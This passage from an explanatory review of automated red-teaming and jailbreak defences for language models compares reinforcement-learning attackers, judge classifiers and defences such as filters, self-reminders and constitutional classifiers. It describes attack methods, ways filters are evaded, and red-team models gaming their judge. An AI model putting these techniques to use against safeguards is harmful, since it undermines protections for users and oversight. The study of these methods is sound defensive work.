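The second method puts five of these questions into the red-team model's prompt as examples. It draws each one with a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the question's score and the temperature τ is 0.1. A question that scores 0.9 is therefore e⁸, or about 2,981, times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.1. Such a strong preference is necessary because successful questions are rare. In a pool with 4 questions at 0.9 for every 96 at 0.1, a single draw would pick a high scorer 99% of the time, compared with about 8% at τ = 1.

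The third method trains the red-team model briefly on the successful questions. The fourth uses reinforcement learning with this reward:

R = −log(1 − r(x, y))

Weng gives the reward as r, the classifier's score, which is how Perez and colleagues state their general aim. The logarithmic reward, −log(1 − r), gives much larger rewards to answers that score close to 1. Scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 earn rewards of about 0.7, 2.3 and 4.6.

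A model trained only on this reward could settle on one successful question and repeat it. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

loss = (1 − α) × (reinforcement learning loss) + α × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

With α at 0.3, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model kept generating one kind of question that worked. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as successful and as varied as those written by paid human attackers. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from any automated method, so each approach may find failures that the other misses.

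### Keeping the attacks varied

A developer learns little more from a thousand versions of one question than from the first. In *FLIRT*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used a red-team model without training it. Its prompt starts with a few hand-written examples, and each new attack that succeeds may replace one of them. They tested the method mainly on image generators.

The rule for replacing examples affects both how often the attack succeeds and how varied its prompts are. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, keeping the highest-scoring examples produced unsafe images 85% of the time, but only 57% of the prompts were unique. Replacing only the most recent example gave 63% success and 94% unique prompts, and a mixture of the two rules gave 70% and 97%. Perez and colleagues' few-shot method succeeded 34% of the time, with 98% unique prompts. Weng describes replacing only the most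 recent example as quite limited in diversity. These figures don't support that, although a prompt counts as unique even if it differs from another by one word.

Amazon (2025) later adapted FLIRT to test its Nova models in several languages, in multi-turn conversations and with non-text inputs. Amazon also used it to look for harmless requests that the models wrongly refused.

Weng herself returned to the problem in a paper with three OpenAI colleagues. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separated the choice of a goal from the search for an attack. One language model writes many different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether an answer meets it. They then train a second model to attack. It makes several attempts at each goal and earns more for attempts whose style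 differs from earlier ones. The total reward is a product:

R = success × similarity to an example attack × difference from past attempts × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt, and the difference term only to later ones. Multiplying the terms stops the attacker from neglecting any of them. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher sum than three scores of 0.5 but a lower product (0.081 against 0.125).

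The table shows the results against GPT-4 Turbo, with OpenAI's moderation tool as the judge. A higher diversity figure means more varied attacks.

| Method | Success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Reinforcement learning on the judge's score alone | 96% | 0.02 |
| The same with a reward for novelty | 69% | 0.08 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 |
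| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 |

The new methods succeeded somewhat less often but produced much more varied attacks. But when Beutel and colleagues checked whether the answers met the specific goals, success fell to 15% for the version with one attempt and 3% for the versions with several. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the moderation tool and ignored the goals. This problem did not arise in a separate test on prompt injection, where success was judged only by the goal-specific question, and the best method succeeded 42% of the time.

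### Who judges the judge?

Weng warns that reinforcement learning is especially likely to exploit small flaws in the classifier used as judge. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the source of the novelty reward, includes an example. The red-team model asked how to tell whether a cat was a good friend, and the target politely replied that cats cannot be friends with humans. The classifier gave this reply a 98.7% probability of being toxic. The paper also reports that no human participant got an answer that scored above 50%, and presents this as evidence of the strength of automated red-teaming. Another possible explanation is that the participants were looking for answers that were actually toxic.

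Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, tried to improve the judge by building a separate one for each target model. They collect a varied sample of the target's outputs, have people label them, train a classifier on the labels, and then train an attacker against that classifier. In their main experiment, they looked for false statements by GPT-3, using 20,000 of its sentences that people had labelled as commonly known to be true, commonly known to be false, or neither.

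For comparison, Casper and colleagues trained another classifier on an existing set of true and false claims. The attacker succeeded in eliciting outputs that this classifier marked as false 95% of the time, but they were mostly toxic or violent text that made no true or false claim. With the classifier trained on the new human labels, the attacker instead elicited text about political controversies of the kind that often attract misinformation. Casper and colleagues judged this difference by reading samples and did not count the false statements, so it is suggestive but not a measured gain in accuracy.

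Weng draws the wrong lesson from one part of this study. Casper and colleagues also had ChatGPT label the sentences, and it agreed with the human labels only 54% of the time. Because classifiers trained on the two sets of labels reached comparable accuracy, Weng concludes that replacing human annotators with models is quite feasible. Casper and colleagues concluded the opposite for this task. The attacker easily fooled the classifier trained on ChatGPT's labels. The text it produced was toxic or resembled computer code, and had no apparent tendency to be false. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary sentences is a poor guide to how well it will resist a program that searches for its mistakes.

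Automated judges distort results even when nobody trains an attacker against them. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared automated judges' scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Searching for refusal phrases, as Zou and colleagues did, overstated harm by 0.48 on average, the largest error of any method. OpenAI's moderation tool understated it by 0.16, and was off by 0.76 on answers that people considered at least partly harmful. The success rates in Beutel and colleagues' table rest on the same tool, which is a reason to treat them with caution.

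Souly and colleagues' own judge is a language model that scores an answer by this formula:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

An answer that doesn't refuse but gets only 0.25 for each quality scores 0.25, whereas a phrase search would give it 1. This judge's average score was within 0.01 of the human average, though its individual scores differed from the human ones by 0.08 on average.

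Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreak prompts tend to make a model's answers worse. They applied 37 of them to a model without safety training, and to GPT-4o with harmless exam questions, so that refusals could not affect the results. The prompts that were best at overcoming refusals elsewhere tended to lower answer quality the most. Wei and colleagues' success rates therefore show how often a model stopped refusing, but are a weaker measure of how much help an attacker got. Still, an attacker who chose the best of the 37 prompts for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three safety-trained models in the study, including GPT-4o.

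### Using the judge as a filter

Casper and colleagues raise a more basic objection to automated red-teaming. A developer that already has a good classifier of harmful text can simply use it to block harmful answers. Weng mentions the objection but does not answer it.

The objection is strong when the same classifier serves as both judge and filter. The filter would have blocked every answer counted as a successful attack, and red-teaming cannot reveal the harmful answers that the classifier misses. Ganguli and colleagues' results also support the objection, because rejection sampling works much like a filter and gave the best protection at every model size.

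But a judge in a laboratory can do things that a filter cannot. In their tests of prompt injection, Beutel and colleagues told the judge what response the planted instruction was meant to produce. A filter in a real product would not have this information, and the same answer could be right for one user and wrong for another. A judge that makes many mistakes can still be useful if people check what it finds, as Perez and colleagues recommend, but a filter with the same error rate would block many harmless answers. Red-teaming can also show developers what to fix. Perez and colleagues used their results to identify text to remove from the chatbot's training data.

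A filter also has to be able to interpret the text it checks. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter that cannot decode Base64 would let through both the encoded request and the encoded answer.

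## Defences and how they have held up

Weng's closing section on defences starts with a formula from research on images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described attack and defence as a single problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input and y is its correct label. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, such as shifting every pixel slightly. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches S for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low even after that attack. At the solution, the loss is lowest over the weights and highest over the changes, like the middle of a saddle, so mathematicians call this a saddle-point problem.

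Suppose a classifier multiplies its two inputs by the weights 2 and −1, adds the results to get a score, and answers +1 if the score is positive. The input (1, 0.5), whose true label is +1, scores 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. If an attacker may change each number by up to 0.3, the most damaging change is to lower the first and raise the second by the full 0.3. The score falls to 2 × 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6, and the answer is still correct. If each number may change by up to 0.6, the score can fall to 2 × 0.4 − 1.1 = −0.3, and the classifier's answer flips.

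Training against this attack would adjust the weights to resist it. With weights of 2 and 0, the same attack leaves a score of 0.8, so the attack fails on this input. But the classifier no longer uses the second number, so it will do worse on inputs where that number matters. Making a classifier more robust often reduces its accuracy in this way.

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the current model, then trains it on the attacked inputs as if they were ordinary examples. Mądry and colleagues attacked by taking many small gradient steps. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around an image, it always reached a similar loss, which suggests that gradient methods would not find a much stronger attack.

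On handwritten digits, a simple one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. An adversarially trained network was still 89.3% accurate against the strongest attack in the study. On small colour photographs, the adversarially trained network was only 45.8% accurate under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Weng writes that a larger network is more robust even without adversarial training, but the study's claim covers only one-step attacks.

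Weng notes that the formula for adversarial training was meant for classifiers with continuous inputs. It fits text less well because there is no agreed set S of small changes. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a jailbreak prompt may add hundreds of words. The search also has to move between separate tokens, so finding the inner maximum takes a great deal of computation. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) estimates that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout, and if the search for them is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks.

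### Reminding the model to behave

The simplest defence in the post is an instruction. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, placed one reminder to answer responsibly before the user's message and another after it. They combined 58 jailbreak prompts with 10 harmful requests and measured these success rates in percent:

| Model | Without reminder | With reminder |
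|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4 | 20.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2 | 14.2 | 5.0 |
| Vicuna | 86.7 | 69.6 |

The attack success rate on ChatGPT without the reminder is high partly because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that worked on it more than 20% of the time. The reminder helped least on Vicuna, which had little safety training.

ChatGPT's results on 12 standard language tasks changed little. The largest fall, from 72.9% to 69.0%, was in judging whether one sentence follows from another, apparently because the model chose "neutral" more often. Weng, who cites an earlier version of the paper, mentions more cautious creative writing and confusion when the task is to label text as safe or unsafe. Xie and colleagues also found that answers contained more statements about being a responsible AI, which users may find tiresome.

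### Filtering and rewriting the prompt

Jain and colleagues tested three ways of stopping GCG before the prompt reaches the model. One, a perplexity filter, rejects prompts that are too improbable under a language model, checking either the whole prompt or short stretches of it. Suppose a prompt has 80 tokens of prose with an average loss of 3, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with an average loss of 10. The whole prompt has an average loss of 4.4, or a perplexity of about 81, not far above the prose's 20. But a ten-token window inside the gibberish has a perplexity of about 22,000.

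In paraphrasing, another model (here ChatGPT) rewords the prompt, which usually removes the suffix. Retokenisation splits some tokens into smaller pieces, on the theory that an attack string depends on its exact tokens. The table gives GCG's success rates in percent.

| Defence | Vicuna | Guanaco | Cost to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 96 | None |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 0 | Blocks 6% of harmless prompts, or 9% with windows |
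| Paraphrasing | 5 | 33 | Answer quality falls by roughly 10 to 15% |
| Retokenisation | 52 | 52 | Answers win 4 to 7 points fewer comparisons with another model's |

Without any suffix, the harmful requests succeeded 5% of the time on Vicuna and 31% on Guanaco, so paraphrasing removed nearly all of GCG's effect. Retokenisation did much less. It also raised the success rate of requests without a suffix on Vicuna from 6% to 11%, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse only normally tokenised text. Weng says retokenisation cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to 40%, which is a little lower than the 52% in the paper's table for Guanaco.

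The perplexity filter appears to catch attacks perfectly, but it also blocks harmless prompts. If a million prompts include 100 attacks, a filter that catches every attack and blocks 9% of the rest will block about 90,000 harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest using the filter to select prompts for further checks.

An attacker can also respond by searching for fluent text. Jain and colleagues added perplexity to GCG's loss, much as UAT-LM had done for triggers, and found it hard to optimise for both fluency and attack success. A shorter, ten-token suffix worked best, but it succeeded only 52% of the time and got past the windowed filter in 32% of cases.

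AutoDAN, which Liu and colleagues published in the same month as Weng's post, starts from hand-written jailbreak prompts and searches for variations that still read as prose. They reported that AutoDAN's prompts got past perplexity filters. The jailbreak prompts shared online are also mostly readable, so a perplexity filter does little against them.

### Is adversarial training the strongest defence?

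Weng writes that adversarial training is "considered as the strongest defense" but reduces performance somewhat. Jain and colleagues, whose experiments she cites next, say this only of "a number of domains" and refer to research on images. In their own tests on a language model, adversarial training was the least effective defence.

Jain et al. (2023) took Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, and trained it further on data in which 20% of the examples paired a harmful request with a refusal. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 95% to 89% without an attack, but only from 96% to 95% with a GCG suffix. In a second version, they also trained the model away from the harmful answers in the data. This model repeated the same word for almost every prompt, so they did not measure its robustness. Weng mistakenly attributes the first version's small drop in attack success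 to the second.

Both versions used harmful requests written by Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers, because finding GCG suffixes during training would have taken too long. Adversarial training in Mądry and colleagues' sense searches for the worst-case attack as the model trains, and neither version did this. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well the full method would work.

Qi and colleagues trained on interrupted harmful answers, which also weakened GCG. Their result suggests an approach that takes less work, because they did not need to find any attacks first. Weng's statement was a reasonable hope carried over from images, but in 2023 there was little direct evidence that it held for language models.

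### Teaching models whose instructions come first

Six months after the post, Weng co-wrote *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024), which argues that prompt injections and many other attacks work because a model gives all text the same authority. Its remedy is to rank the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and text from web pages and other tools last.

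Users could not ask anything of a model that ignored all lower-ranked instructions, so Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of training data. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

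"The Instruction Hierarchy" (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source and follow the higher-ranked ones when they conflict. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreak prompts by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Scores on general ability tests stayed about the same. Stating the ranking in the system message as a reminder, without the training, worked much less well.

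However, the model did worse than before on two tests of harmless requests, one with questions about its system message and the other with permitted requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues had made both tests difficult on purpose and expected little effect in normal use. They also warned that powerful attacks would probably still succeed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises more serious violations more heavily.

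### Defences inside the model

Other researchers work with the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. CircuitBreaker, a training method from 2024, pushes the activations that accompany harmful answers away from their usual values and keeps those for harmless text in place. The model loses the ability to continue a harmful answer coherently, rather than learning to refuse particular requests. Hidden State Guard leaves the model unchanged and uses a classifier to check its activations for signs of an attack.

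Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on jailbreaks, compared these two methods with three others on two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their measure is the share of successful attacks that a defence prevents:

(success rate before − success rate after) / success rate before

Reductions are relative, so a fall from 40% to 10% counts as a 75% reduction. The table gives unweighted averages over the 13 attacks, and separate results for ActorBreaker, an attack that spreads over several turns of a conversation.

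| Defence | Llama, all attacks | Mistral, all attacks | Llama, ActorBreaker | Mistral, ActorBreaker | Added seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 91% | 31% | 62% | 15% | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard, checking prompts | 58% | 69% | 52% | 21% | 0.8 |
| Hidden State Guard | 92% | 88% | 46% | 32% | 3.2 |
| Aligner, a model that rewrites answers | 39% | 45% | 2% | 65% | 29.7 |
| CircuitBreaker | 77% | 71% | 24% | 63% | 0.2 |

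The self-reminder protected Llama very well but Mistral, which has weaker safety training, poorly. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' results for Vicuna. Reading the activations gave the best overall protection, but it missed more than half of the successful multi-turn attacks on both models. Xu and colleagues also say such defences still need to be tested against attackers who know about them and try to keep the activations looking normal.

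CircuitBreaker adds almost no delay because the extra computation happens during training, and it slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks. Aligner was slow, and it lowered accuracy more because it sometimes rewrote correct answers into wrong ones.

### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic has gone furthest in developing the idea, raised in the previous section, that a good judge of harmful text could serve as a filter. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. They translated and reworded the examples, added known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the result. The input classifier checks the prompt, while the output classifier estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful and can stop it midway.

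They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work for most questions in a field. Someone without training who wanted to build a weapon would need many reliable answers, so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally would help much less than a universal one.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their classifier and offered up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the output.

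The 3,000 hours of attacks were made on an early version of the defence, which refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. They are not evidence about the later version, which refused an extra 0.38% of real user traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs. In a separate test, the later version blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

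*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, addressed a weakness in this design. A classifier that sees only the answer can miss harm that is obvious to someone who also knows the question. The paper replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier that reads the question and answer together. Attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The older rate would give about four in 226,000 queries, so the improvement could partly be luck. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run.

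A cheaper classifier saves money by checking all traffic first and passing roughly 10% of it to the main classifier. It costs about a third as much as the main one, so if the main classifier costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. Many false alarms are acceptable from the cheaper classifier because an alarm only leads to a second check.

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the protected model has already computed:

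p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability. The probe adds almost no computation and catches some attacks that a separate classifier misses. The complete system uses a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, a million harmless messages would produce about 500 false alarms, compared with 3,800 extra refusals for the 2025 version. In over 1,700 hours, attackers found no universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

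These are the best combined figures for protection and overhead of any study described here, but they cover one narrow field and depend on who the attackers are. The paid testers found no fully universal jailbreak for the intermediate system with two classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside that programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

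### Why a defence needs an attacker who adapts

Testing a defence with existing attacks shows how it performs against attackers who do not know about it. Once a company deploys the defence, attackers can study how it responds and adapt. Paraphrasing, for example, removed nearly all of the effect of GCG, an existing attack. Jain and colleagues then attacked a paraphraser whose weights they had, and found a prompt that made it reproduce an adversarial string exactly. They expect this to be much harder when the weights are secret.

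A weak adaptive test can be as misleading as no adaptive test. Xie and colleagues concluded that the self-reminder defence was generally robust after trying two prompts that told ChatGPT to ignore instructions outside them, but a determined attacker would try many more.

For years, researchers repeatedly published defences for image models that others soon broke with attacks designed for the purpose. In October 2023, Schwinn and colleagues warned in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that work on language models could repeat this pattern, and showed how easily one recent defence could appear stronger than it was. Weng's post makes this point only about perplexity filters. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

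### Unsolved, but more expensive to break

Xu and colleagues also ran their 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The average success rate was 59% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini, 23% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They attribute the improvement to more red-teaming, several layers of protection and training models to reason about safety before answering.

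Newer models are not always safer, however. The rate was 62% on both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025. Averages also understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one attack that works, and the most successful one on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked 80% of the time. Developers have since replaced all these models.

Rando and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that defending models against adversarial attacks is getting harder. After a decade of research, image classifiers still fail when images are altered in small ways that are easy to define and measure. For language models, researchers have not even agreed on which changes an attacker may make or what counts as a successful attack.

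Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) support this pessimism but also show progress. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. But for requests about biological misuse, finding a universal jailbreak took 40 times as much expert time in one model as in another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

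The two findings are compatible. No developer has a model that resists every permitted attack, which is the standard set by Mądry and colleagues' formula, but a defence that takes hours of skilled work to break will still stop many people. The 40-fold figure compares only two models on one kind of request, and AISI says that protection varies widely. Attackers also need that expert time only until someone shares a working method or automates the search. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.
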